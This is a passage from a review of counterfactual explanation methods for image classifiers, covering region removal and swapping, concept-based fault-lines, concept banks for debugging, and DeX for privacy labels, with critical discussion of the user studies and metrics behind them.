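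The materials also limit the conclusion. A digit or a doodle has a few strokes and no background, and it is much easier to say what a typical one looks like than what a typical street scene in which a car can turn right looks like. The doodle results, including the rotor blades, come from only five people. They still suggest that people think in terms of named parts, because the participants could have put their marks anywhere but put them where a helicopter has such a part.

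The four algorithms also do not represent what is possible now, since none of them uses a diffusion model. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) reran VLK and a pixel search based on that of Wachter and colleagues, aiming at every possible target class within a limited number of steps. VLK reached the target class in 67% of attempts on MNIST and 66% on CIFAR-10, while the pixel search did so in 61% and 92% respectively. VLK's pull towards a prototype did not guarantee a natural-looking result either. Kareem and colleagues measured how closely neighbouring pixels resemble each other, on a scale where random speckle scores about 0 and large smooth patches score close to 1. VLK's digits averaged 0.50 and the pixel search's digits averaged 0.68. One of VLK's attempts to turn a 7 into a 3 had a checkerboard pattern in the corner.

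The simple datasets, at least, are still in use. *CounterFlow* (2026), which introduces a newer generative method, also evaluates it on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Typical examples helped people feel they understood

A much larger experiment had already used QuickDraw to test explanations on the people who made the drawings. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) showed 1,150 users examples from the recogniser's training data. Some users saw drawings of what they had been asked to draw, such as other people's avocados. Others saw similar drawings from different classes, such as pears or potatoes, which are counterfactual in the loose sense that they show what drawings with a different label look like.

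When the recogniser failed, users who saw examples from the same class felt they understood the system better and rated its capability higher. Contrasting examples did not always improve users' views of it. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the system's limitations and surprised people. Another possible explanation, from Delaney and colleagues, is that users could see examples from up to three contrasting classes at once. Delaney and colleagues also report that neither kind of example had an effect when the recogniser was right.

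This fits the preference for typical examples in the editing experiment, but the improvement was in how well people felt they understood the recogniser. Cai and colleagues did not report that users became better at predicting its output. People can feel they understand a system without predicting it better, as Delaney and colleagues note in discussing a simulated app that advised people with diabetes about insulin. Counterfactual explanations did not improve people's predictions of the app, and people followed its advice even when it was wrong. If contrasting examples did expose the recogniser's limitations, a lower opinion of it may have been more accurate.

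### How often researchers test counterfactuals on people

Experiments like these are rare. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) report that 36 out of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, or 31%, included a user study. Delaney and colleagues, citing this count, also write 31% but give the figures as "36 out of 127", which is 28%.

| What the papers did | Count given by Keane and colleagues | Share |
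|---|---|---|
| Ran any user study on counterfactuals | 36 of 117 papers | 31% |
| Tested the method they proposed on users | 25 of 100 method papers | 25% |
| Compared methods with each other on users | 7 of 100 method papers | 7% |

Keane and colleagues also write that users had tested only 21% of the 100 methods, but their own count is 25. They probably divided 25 by all 117 papers. Delaney and colleagues write that about 7% of methods were tested on users at all, but that is the share tested against a rival method. Of the studies that used images, they consider only three informative: the one by Cai and colleagues, one on swapping regions between photographs of birds, and one on naming concepts to add or remove.

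In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for explainable AI as a whole. They found 18,254 papers on the subject in a database. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people. This method misses every paper that mentions its user study only in the main text. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. The true share is therefore probably well above 0.7%. A survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had tested an explanation on people.

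The quality of these studies is also a problem. Suh and colleagues found that many of the papers only asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

### Whether standard metrics agree with human ratings

Most researchers compute metrics instead, which is reasonable if the metrics match what people value. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, using tables of data on mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, not images. Because the tables have named columns, the metrics ought to have a better chance of matching human judgement there than they do with pixels.

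Liedeker and colleagues generated counterfactuals with the method that Delaney and colleagues call VLK. They had 167 people rate 85 of these counterfactuals, with about 24 ratings for each. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five answers and compared the average with seven standard metrics, including the number of changed columns, the distance from the original record and the distance from the training data.

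The trust score was the only metric that correlated reliably with the average rating across all 85 counterfactuals. It divides a counterfactual's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from the predicted class. The correlation was 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The correlations also differed between tables. For mushrooms, several metrics of size and distance correlated negatively with ratings of detail and satisfaction (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity, completeness and the trust score correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely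 no", so this inference holds only if they reversed the scores first, which they don't mention doing. The overall correlations are weak whichever way the scale runs.

Combining metrics helped little. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model and scored the predictions by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The best kind of model averaged −0.474. In the case they show in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, that model's best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

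With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per table, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Individual raters also agreed poorly with one another, which limits how well any metric could match them. The results are evidence against using these metrics in place of human judgments, but they don't rule out a modest correlation between the two.

There is no comparable test of image metrics, but Kareem and colleagues checked whether such metrics correlate with each other. They compared IM1 with another plausibility score, based on how closely a counterfactual resembles real images of the target class. The correlation was 0.014 across 22,877 MNIST counterfactuals and −0.066 across 12,353 from CIFAR-10. The two scores are almost unrelated, so they cannot both be close substitutes for human judgement.

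## Swapping regions between photographs of birds

People who corrected a misclassified doodle tended to add whole parts, such as a helicopter's rotor blades. A search for counterfactuals can partly imitate this by changing regions of the picture instead of individual pixels.

### Removing regions

The simplest region method only takes things away. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, adapted it from a method that looks for the words whose removal would change how a model classifies a document. They call it SEDC, short for Search for EviDence Counterfactual. A standard algorithm first divides the photograph into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. SEDC then looks for a set of segments $E$ such that

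$$C(I \setminus E) \neq c \qquad \text{and} \qquad C(I \setminus E') = c \;\text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E$$

where $I$ is the image, $C$ the classifier and $c$ the original class. The second condition means that the explanation contains nothing superfluous.

A photograph of a chihuahua, divided into 37 segments, has about 137 billion possible sets of segments, so SEDC doesn't try them all. It removes each segment by itself. If the class never changes, it picks the segment whose removal lowered the original class's score most and tries removing each of the others along with it. For the chihuahua, removing two segments near the nose changed the output to "French bulldog", and the search took at least 73 runs of the classifier. The shortcut does not guarantee the second condition, but in a test on 100 photographs of cats, Vermeire and Martens found a smaller sufficient set for only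 two.

They also compared SEDC with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that rank segments by importance. When they removed the same number of top-ranked segments as SEDC had needed, the class changed in only 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP. The segments that contribute most to a score therefore do not always determine the choice between two classes.

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a removed region must be filled with something. Black changes little in a dark photograph, and any other fixed colour has the same problem in some photographs. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves rough shapes, so Vermeire and Martens expect it to work less well when outlines decide the class. For a photograph of a warplane, they instead averaged out the colours of the removed segments, and the output became "wing". Such a result shows how the classifier responds to a flat patch of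 colour in that place, which may differ from how it would respond if the object had never been there. Trying several fills is a sensible check. For the chihuahua, the explanation was the nose whether the fill was averaged colours, blurring or random pixels.

A variant called SEDC-T removes segments from an image to change its classification to a chosen class. Vermeire and Martens applied it to 2,121 misclassified photographs, with the correct class as the target, and it succeeded within 15 seconds for 86% of them. The classifier had labelled one photograph of a beacon "missile", and SEDC-T corrected the label by removing clouds that looked like a missile's exhaust plume. Many of the failures were photographs of a computer mouse on a desk. In one of them, the classifier still did not output "mouse" after SEDC-T had removed everything except the mouse.

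Removing parts of a photograph cannot add evidence that the photograph lacks. If a classifier fails to recognise a red-winged blackbird because the red patch is hardly visible, removing parts of the image will not reveal the reason.

### Copying regions from another photograph

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses a second photograph, called the distractor, to supply the evidence that the query image lacks. The distractor can be any image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. The method identifies which regions of the query image would have to look like which regions of the distractor for the output to change to that class.

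The swap takes place inside the network. Goyal and colleagues split the network into a feature stage $f$ and a decision stage $g$. For a bird photograph, $f$ produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers in each, and each cell corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph. The decision stage turns the 49 cells into a log-probability for every species. With $I$ as the query image and $I'$ as the distractor, the edited grid is

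$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

- $a$ is a list of 49 zeros and ones, with a 1 for each cell of the query that the method replaces.
- $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells, so that any of them can go to any position.
- $\circ$ multiplies all the numbers in a cell by that cell's 0 or 1.

The best explanation has the fewest ones in $a$ among those for which $g$ ranks the target class highest. The number of ones serves as the distance $d$ in the general formula.

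Finding the smallest set of swaps that changes the class would mean checking far too many combinations. Goyal and colleagues instead try every possible swap of one cell, 2,401 in all for two grids of 49 cells, and keep the one that most raises the log-probability of the target class. They repeat this with the remaining cells until the class changes.

One test of the method uses a dataset called SHAPES, whose images are simple enough to work through by hand. Each image is a grid of 3 by 3 squares, one of which contains a circle, a square or a triangle. That shape is the image's label. Suppose the query has a circle in the middle right cell and the distractor has a square in the bottom left cell. There are 81 possible single swaps. Copying the square into an empty cell would leave the circle in place, and copying an empty cell over the circle would leave no shape at all. The best swap copies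 the square over the circle. In the test, the method found the right pair of cells every time, which shows that the search works when one cell holds all the evidence. The search is harder in a photograph of a bird, because the evidence is spread over many cells and nobody knows in advance which of them the classifier uses.

The harder test used CUB, a set of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 15 body parts marked by annotators. The classifier identified the species correctly in 79.4% of the test photographs. Changing its output took an average of 7.4 swaps when the target was a random species and 5.3 when it was a similar one. The swapped cells lay on the bird 97% of the time. In one example, the classifier had mistaken a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, and the method copied in the red wing patch.

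Goyal and colleagues also checked how much the explanation depends on the choice of distractor. The first swap replaced the same cell of the query in 78% of cases when they used different photographs of the same target species, but in 42% when they changed the target species. This is roughly the desired result, since the explanation should depend on the target species and not on which photograph of it is used.

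Trying every pair of cells is slow. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) avoids the search by multiplying three heatmaps, which mark evidence for the predicted species, places without evidence for the target species, and places where the classifier is confident. It repeats this for the distractor with the two species exchanged, then shows the two highlighted regions side by side. This was more than 1,000 times faster than the method of Goyal and colleagues on one network, and more than 50 times faster on another. However, SCOUT never carries out the swap, so it does not confirm that exchanging the two regions would change the classifier's output.

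### When a head replaces a wing

Goyal and colleagues' search chooses swaps only by the target class's score, so it may replace a part with something quite different. In one of their examples, a bird's long legs replaced another bird's head. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar case in which a head replaces a wing. With Goyal and colleagues' method, only 8.3% of the swaps on CUB exchanged cells containing the same marked body part.

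They added a term that rewards swaps between similar parts. A second network $u$, which had learned from photographs without any labels, describes each cell by a list of numbers. The similarity of cell $i$ in the query to cell $j$ in the distractor is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u'_j / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(u_i \cdot u'_k / \tau)}$$

The product $u_i \cdot u'_j$ is large when the two descriptions match, and dividing by the sum over all the distractor's cells turns the result into a probability. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the best match stands out. At each step the search now picks the swap that maximises

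$$\log p(c') + \lambda \log s_{ij}$$

where $p(c')$ is the classifier's probability for the target class after the swap and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The bird classifier's own features would not do for $u$. That classifier has learned to separate one kind of beak from another, whereas the similarity term needs a network that puts all beaks together.

Vandenhende and colleagues also let the search draw on several distractors of the target species, because the useful part may be hidden or turned away in any one photograph. To save time, they compute the similarities first and run the decision stage only on the 10% of swaps with the most similar cells. Their results on CUB show what each change contributes:

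| Version | Swaps between the same part | Swaps needed | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, one distractor | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With the similarity term | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With many distractors | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, most similar 10% only | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The paper's summary describes the method as 27% more consistent and an order of magnitude faster than a competing one. The share of matching swaps rose by 27 percentage points, from 8.3% to 35.3%, so it more than quadrupled. The speedup is relative to an unfiltered search through many distractors, and the original method with one distractor is still slightly faster than the new one. Nearly two thirds of the swaps still don't match by this measure, though Vandenhende and colleagues point out that the measure is strict, since a wing can extend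 over two cells while its marker lies in only one.

Vandenhende and colleagues say that the similarity term does not make the explanations less faithful, because the original classifier still scores every edited grid. This is true of each swap separately. But with one distractor, the term raised the number of swaps needed from 5.5 to 6.8, so it steers the search away from some of the swaps to which the classifier responds most strongly. If a classifier does react to a head where a wing should be, knowing that could be useful. Ilyas and colleagues' warning about methods that force explanations to look sensible applies here too, though the loss of faithfulness seems modest.

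### Teaching people to tell birds apart

All three groups tested their explanations by using them to teach people bird species. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, 26 machine learning graduate students averaged 6.2 sessions each. Each session covered two species, which the students knew only as Alpha and Bravo, with nine training photographs and five test photographs. After a wrong answer in training, some students were told only that they were wrong, some also saw an ordinary heatmap, and others also saw the two regions that the counterfactual method would swap. Students got no help with the test photographs.

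Students who had seen the counterfactual regions classified 78.8% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 74.3% for heatmaps and 71.1% for no explanation. Goyal and colleagues report that the advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and the advantage over heatmaps only at 51%. If heatmaps and counterfactual regions were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference this large about half the time. In a smaller test with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with counterfactual regions and 61.7% without them.

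Delaney and colleagues, who quote the highest figure as 77.8%, object that a design like this needs more than 100 participants and a confidence level of at least 95%. They call the results "indicative rather than conclusive". Each student worked through several pairs of species, so the experiment produced about 800 test answers, which is more information than one would expect from the number of students. Even so, the results are not a good reason to prefer counterfactual regions to heatmaps.

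Another problem, noted by Wang and Vasconcelos, is that the feedback in that experiment showed whole photographs with boxes drawn on them, so learners could have picked up differences outside the boxes. In their own experiment they darkened everything except the highlighted regions and chose two warblers that colour alone does not distinguish. Before training, every participant answered "don't know" to every photograph. After seeing ten pairs of photographs, participants shown the highlighted regions classified 95% correctly, compared with 60% for people shown randomly chosen regions and 77% for people shown the photographs fully lit. The comparison with random regions improves the design, but the experiment covered only one pair of species, so the evidence is limited.

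Vandenhende and colleagues repeated this experiment with 155 pairs of species and 25 paid online workers. The workers saw ten pairs of photographs with everything blurred except the regions to swap, then sorted test photographs into "class A" and "class B". The researchers limited each method to one distractor to keep the comparison fair.

| What learners saw | Goyal and colleagues | Wang and Vasconcelos | Vandenhende and colleagues |
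|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 71.1% | – | – |
| Random regions | – | 60% | – |
| Whole photographs, fully lit | – | 77% | – |
| Ordinary heatmap | 74.3% | – | – |
| Regions from the first swapping method | 78.8% | – | 76.7% |
| Regions from SCOUT | – | 95% | 77.4% |
| Regions from the similarity method | – | – | 80.5% |

SCOUT's score fell from 95% to 77.4% once the experiment covered many pairs of species. The similarity method did best, but only by about three points. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment could not measure how much any of the three methods helped.

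The difference was much larger, 82.1% against 64.3% and 62.8%, when Vandenhende and colleagues picked photographs for which their method matched body parts better than the others. This supports the idea that people learn more from comparing a beak with a beak than with a wing. Because the selection favoured their method, the result does not show how the methods compare in general.

The learners in this last experiment saw only the first swap. Changing the classifier's output usually took several swaps, so most of the learners probably did not see a complete counterfactual.

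A more basic limitation is that all three experiments scored people's answers against the true species, not the classifier's outputs, so the scores measure whether people learned about birds. Suppose a classifier recognises a seabird by the water behind it. An explanation that highlighted the water would be faithful and would help people predict the classifier's mistakes, but it would probably score badly because it would teach them little about the bird. An explanation that highlighted the beak would score well but hide the classifier's reliance on the water. Learning the species helps people understand the classifier only to the extent that the classifier uses the same features as a good birdwatcher.

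### Keeping the swaps on the bird

Later work has continued to make the swaps look more sensible. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, November 2025) notes that the similarity term can match background with background, such as one patch of sky with another, and proposes restricting the swaps to the animal. Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects, marks which cells belong to the bird. The method multiplies this outline by a heatmap of the classifier's decision, which gives background cells a weight of zero, and then tries the bird's cells in order of weight.

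The gains over the method of Vandenhende and colleagues are small. On CUB with one type of network, the share of swaps between the same body part rose from 35.3% to 36.5%, and the number of swaps needed fell from 3.9 to 3.8. With another type of network, the number of swaps fell from 3.2 to 3.0, but the share between the same body part fell from 30.2% to 29.1%. The clearest benefit is speed, since ordering the cells roughly halved the total running time in one comparison. Zhang and colleagues did not test the explanations on people, and they concede that relying on an outside model makes the method more complex and possibly less interpretable.

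The restriction also has a drawback that these measures do not capture. Zhang and colleagues treat background cells as meaningless, but many spurious correlations are likely to be in the background. Editing only the bird makes sense for teaching people about birds, but it cannot show that a classifier relies on the water.

A related method by Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, starts only from misclassified photographs, which is closer to what an engineer needs. It suppresses each cell in turn to measure how much the wrong prediction depends on it, then replaces the most important cell with a similar one from a set of 20 correctly classified photographs. It repeats this until the prediction is right or it reaches 100 rounds.

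### Swapped features do not make a photograph

These swapping methods compute the network's output from an edited grid of features, not from a new photograph, and there may be no photograph that would produce that grid. Goyal and colleagues show composite pictures, with a patch of the distractor pasted onto the query, but only as illustrations. The composites often look wrong because the two birds face different ways or differ in size. "With this beak, the bird would have been classified as a cormorant" is a reasonable interpretation of the result, but the classifier was never run on a picture of such a bird.

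It is also unclear how much of a cell's content comes from the region the explanation highlights. Vandenhende and colleagues note that each cell in one of their networks draws on an area 212 pixels wide, in photographs that are 224 pixels wide. In their other network, the area is larger than the whole photograph. A swapped "beak" cell may therefore contain information about the rest of the bird or the water behind it.

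Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this kind of leakage in vision transformers, a newer type of network in which every region can exchange information with every other. They examined classifiers that present parts of the image as evidence for their decisions. When they replaced a part's pixels with a flat average colour, the existing models still assigned that part 75–95% of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere. Their own classifier avoids the leakage by processing each part separately, but like a classifier trained to resist small changes, it is a different model from the one that somebody may want explained.

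The picture is coherent only if the region is redrawn to fit its surroundings. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) does this with a generative model that may change only a region chosen beforehand. In its main example, the classifier correctly labels a photograph "jay", and the target class is "bulbul", another kind of bird. Redrawing either the head or the body alone is enough to change the output. Both pictures are valid counterfactuals for the same decision, so neither shows that the other region doesn't matter.

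## Naming the concepts to add or remove

A swapped region shows where two birds differ, but the reader still has to work out whether the beak's colour, shape or length mattered. An explanation can instead name the concept in words, such as "remove the car on the right" for the street photograph. The methods in this section find such explanations without generating a new image. They change the network's internal activations as adding or removing a concept should change them, then check whether the output changes.

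### Turning a concept into a direction

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers called activations. The usual way to find a concept among them comes from work by Kim and colleagues in 2018. To find "stripes", one runs images with and without stripes through the network and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations:

$$v \cdot a + b > 0 \;\text{ with stripes} \qquad\qquad v \cdot a + b \le 0 \;\text{ without}$$

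Here $a$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, and the list $v$ is the concept direction. Adding a multiple of $v$ to $a$ should make the later layers respond as if the image had more stripes. The separation is rarely perfect. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that these classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy.

If $h$ is the part of the network that turns $a$ into a class score, then $\nabla h(a) \cdot v$ is the rate at which the score rises as one adds stripes. A positive rate doesn't show that any realistic amount of stripes would change the label. To test that, one has to shift $a$ along $v$ and run $h$ on the result.

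### Fault-lines

*CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) borrows the term "fault-lines" from cognitive psychology, where it refers to the features people focus on when they imagine an alternative. In CoCoX, a fault-line is the smallest set of concepts to add to or delete from an image so that the classifier changes its output to a chosen class. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure in detail.

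The method finds its own concepts using the feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. For each class, the method measures how strongly each map affects the class score and keeps the image patches that belong to the most influential maps. It then clusters similar patches from the whole training set, and each cluster counts as one concept. If a cluster consists of patches of fleece, for example, a person looking at them would call the concept "wool".

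Next, the method computes a direction for each concept by separating its activations from random ones. It keeps the concepts that matter most for the predicted class and for the alternative class, which rules out wheels and wings when the choice is between a zebra and a cat. Finally, it solves

$$\min_{\delta_{pred},\, \delta_{alt}} \; \alpha \max\{g_{pred}(I') - g_{alt}(I'),\, -\tau\} + \beta \lVert \delta_{pred} \rVert_1 + \lambda \lVert \delta_{alt} \rVert_1$$

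- $I'$ stands for the changed activations, and $g_{pred}$ and $g_{alt}$ are the scores they produce for the predicted and the alternative class.
- $\delta_{pred}$ has an entry for each concept of the predicted class, −1 to remove it and 0 to leave it.
- $\delta_{alt}$ has an entry for each concept of the alternative class, 1 to add it and 0 to leave it out.
- $\tau$ is the margin by which the alternative class should win.
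- $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ weight the three terms.

In one of the paper's examples, the network labels an animal "goat" and the alternative is "sheep". The fault-line adds wool and removes the beard and horns. The penalty for one addition and two removals is $\lambda + 2\beta$, so the search would leave out the horns if adding wool and removing the beard were enough to change the label to "sheep".

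The formula for $I'$ seems to contain a mistake. It multiplies the original activations by the weighted sum of the directions to remove and by the weighted sum of the directions to add. If there is nothing to remove, the first sum is zero, so the whole product is zero. The formula therefore can't represent an explanation that only adds something, such as the paper's example of adding stripes to a dog to make it a thylacine. The actual program presumably does something else. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) wrote their own version of CoCoX to test it in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, because they found neither the algorithm in CoCoX's code repository nor the settings in the CoCoX paper.

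CX-ToM adds a dialogue that chooses which alternative class to explain. Suppose the network labels a picture "woman". A user who trusts it to recognise people, but not to tell women from men, learns most from the fault-line between "woman" and "man". A user who doubts that it recognises people at all learns more from the fault-line between "woman" and "deer". A second network learns to choose the alternative class from how well earlier users answered questions about the classifier after seeing a fault-line.

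### Testing fault-lines on people

Akula and colleagues write that pixel-level explanations are "not effective at human scale" and that concepts are less ambiguous and more natural for both experts and non-experts. They class the region swaps of Goyal and colleagues as pixel-level explanations.

The 2020 experiment compared fault-lines with eight or nine other kinds of explanation and with no explanation, in ten groups. Twenty machine learning experts and 60 non-experts saw the classifier's outputs with explanations, then predicted its outputs on new images and rated their satisfaction. Unlike the bird experiments, this one scored predictions against the classifier's outputs. Fault-lines did best on both measures, and prediction scores were 30 to 40 percentage points higher than without explanations.

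Delaney and colleagues reply that the experiment was far too small. With ten groups, only two experts saw fault-lines, and each answered five test questions, so the result for experts rests on ten answers. They estimate that a design like this needs several hundred people. They also point out that the training asked participants to name an alternative class, which may have disadvantaged the explanations that weren't counterfactual.

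The 2021 paper reports a larger experiment, with 12 non-experts and five experts in each group and eight test images per person. The scores for predicting the classifier's output were:

| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Heatmap (Grad-CAM) | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| Importance of segments (LIME) | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Importance of concepts (TCAV) | 49.7% | 55.1% |
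| Changed pixels (CEM) | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Swapped regions (Goyal and colleagues) | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines chosen by the dialogue | 72.1% | 74.5% |

These numbers contradict the claim about pixel-level explanations. Changed pixels and swapped regions more than doubled the scores of both groups, an improvement that Akula and colleagues themselves call significant. Fault-lines do seem to work better for non-experts. If we treat the 96 answers in each group as independent, the 18-point lead over swapped regions is about 2.6 times its standard error. For experts, the lead is six points, only about 0.6 times its standard error. The dialogue added just three or four points.

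Akula and colleagues had no automatic way to remove noisy concepts and fault-lines, so they did it by hand, and participants saw better explanations than the method produces by itself. The reported spreads are also hard to understand. With eight test images, a single answer should change a person's score by about 12 points, but the standard deviation among non-experts for fault-lines with the dialogue is 1.1 points. Repeats with two newer networks gave similar rankings, but each group had only four non-experts and two experts.

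### Correcting mistakes with a bank of concepts

Abid and colleagues started from a list of concepts that people had already named. Their list for ordinary photographs had 170 entries, including objects such as a mirror, settings such as snow, textures such as stripes, and image qualities such as blur. They learned each concept's direction from 100 images with the concept and 100 without it, and dropped two concepts whose classifiers were less than 70% accurate.

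Their method explains mistakes. For a zebra that the network has labelled "African hunting dog", it looks for a combination of concepts that would correct the label:

$$\min_{w} \; L\big(t(a + w\tilde{C}),\, y\big) + 0.1\,\lVert w \rVert_1 + 0.01\,\lVert w \rVert_2 \qquad \text{with } w^{\min} \le w \le w^{\max}$$

Here $a$ is the activations of the layer before the output, $t$ is the rest of the network, $y$ is the correct class and $\tilde{C}$ is the bank of directions. The weights $w$ are the explanation. A large positive weight for stripes means adding stripes would help correct the mistake, and a large negative weight for polka dots means removing them would help. The penalties keep most weights close to zero.

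Abid and colleagues scale each direction so that a weight of 1 adds as much of the concept as the strongest example contains. The limits on $w$ prevent the search from adding a concept that is already present, removing one that is absent, or going beyond the strongest example. Without these limits, the explanation for a misclassified image of a dog standing in water might be "add water".

To test the method, they built flaws into 20 classifiers of cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In one training set, for instance, every dog was in snow. The resulting classifier recognised 76% of dogs in snow but only 12% of other dogs. They then gave the method up to 50 misclassified photographs per classifier and checked whether the planted concept was among the top three concepts it named.

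| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% |
| Full method on a classifier without the planted flaw | 4% |
| Their own version of CoCoX | 73% |
| One concept at a time | 91% |
| Full method | 95% |

The full method still found the planted concept in most cases when the flaw was weaker, as long as at least about 20% of the class's training images contained the concept. The comparison with CoCoX is less informative because the replacement program omitted CoCoX's selection of concepts for each class and allowed entries between 0 and 1.

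The test was easier than real debugging because Abid and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, so the flaw could only be in the layer that takes the shifted activations directly as input. A flaw in earlier layers might be harder to find.

A concept that would correct a mistake need not have caused it. In one classifier's training images, elephants appeared only with buildings. The classifier recognised 82% of elephants with buildings and 72% of those without, so about 18 of every 28 mistakes on the second group would probably have happened even with a building in the image. Yet the method ranked "building" among its top three concepts for every mistake it examined. That is correct as a counterfactual, since more evidence of a building would have helped, but an engineer who took the missing building as the cause each time would overestimate how many mistakes came from the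 skewed training images.

The explanation also depends on which concepts are in the list. When Abid and colleagues deleted "snow" from it, the top five concepts for the snow classifier were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. They regard such substitutes as hints. "Mountain" is a reasonable one, but "minibike" and "headlight" would mislead an engineer.

Abid and colleagues also applied the method to medical images. One classifier sorted photographs of skin into 114 conditions, and its training data for allergic contact dermatitis included 259 images of the lightest skin tones but only 24 of dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified images of that condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would have helped most. Another classifier detected collapsed lungs and was trained only on chest X-rays taken from the front or back. The method gave "lateral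 view" the largest negative weight for all 150 misclassified X-rays taken from the side. A dermatologist and a cardiologist found the explanations plausible, but Abid and colleagues left user studies to future work.

For some skin photographs, the method suggested "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues think the directions for these concepts resemble skin textures missing from the concept list, and say that a practitioner can easily discard such suggestions. This is sensible for absurd concepts, but a practitioner who discards whatever looks irrelevant may also discard a spurious correlation that the classifier actually uses.

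### Explaining why a photograph is private

A fixed list of concepts works poorly when the photographs could contain almost anything, so *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) makes a new list for each photograph. Its method, DeX, explains why a classifier labels a photograph as too private to share.

DeX relies on an embedding model, which turns both images and text into lists of numbers in the same space. The classifier reads only the image's list $x$. A vision-language model (a large model that takes images and text and answers in text) describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to tags. DeX then tries every combination of up to three tags, which makes 63 combinations for seven tags. For each combination $c$, it computes

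$$\hat{x} = x - e_c, \qquad e_c \propto E(\text{text naming } c) - E(\text{neutral text})$$

where $E$ is the text encoder and the neutral text might be "a photo of object". The direction therefore comes from two phrases, with no need for labelled example images. If the classifier labels $\hat{x}$ "public", the combination is a counterfactual explanation. DeX keeps those that offer the best trade-offs between the classifier's confidence and similarity to the original, and shows the three that differ most from one another. For a photograph of a driving licence, one explanation was "license, woman, issuing agency".

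Baia and Cavallaro tested DeX on two sets of photographs, PrivacyAlert and VISPR, and compared it with CounTEX, an earlier method that weights a fixed list of concepts. They wrote their own version of CounTEX because its code was not public.

| Measure | DeX | CounTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Private photographs with a counterfactual | 99.4% / 92% | 100% / 100% |
| Concepts changed | At most 3 | Often more than 50 |
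| Tags that a separate program also found in the picture | 75–77% | 35% / 15% |
| Similarity to the original (1 is identical) | About 0.64 | 0.54–0.57 |

Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for PrivacyAlert. The 35% and 15% count only CounTEX's top three concepts.

The success rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because random changes can also produce the label "public". Baia and Cavallaro shifted each image's numbers in 200 random directions. On VISPR, at least one of these shifts produced that label with a confidence above 0.5 for 46% of photographs, and above 0.7 for 26%. On PrivacyAlert, the figures were 22% and 3%. DeX filters out changes with low confidence, which works well for PrivacyAlert but less well for VISPR. The shifts are also large. A similarity of 0.64 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees between the original list of numbers and the changed one. DeX subtracts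 a direction of the same length whether the tag describes a main subject or a detail.

DeX can't report anything that the tags leave out. For a photograph of six people around a table, the description mentioned the people, but the tags were "dining table, chairs, cups, bottle, backpacks, conversation, studies". The explanation would therefore miss the presence of people, which Baia and Cavallaro suspect is enough on its own to make a photograph count as private in this data.

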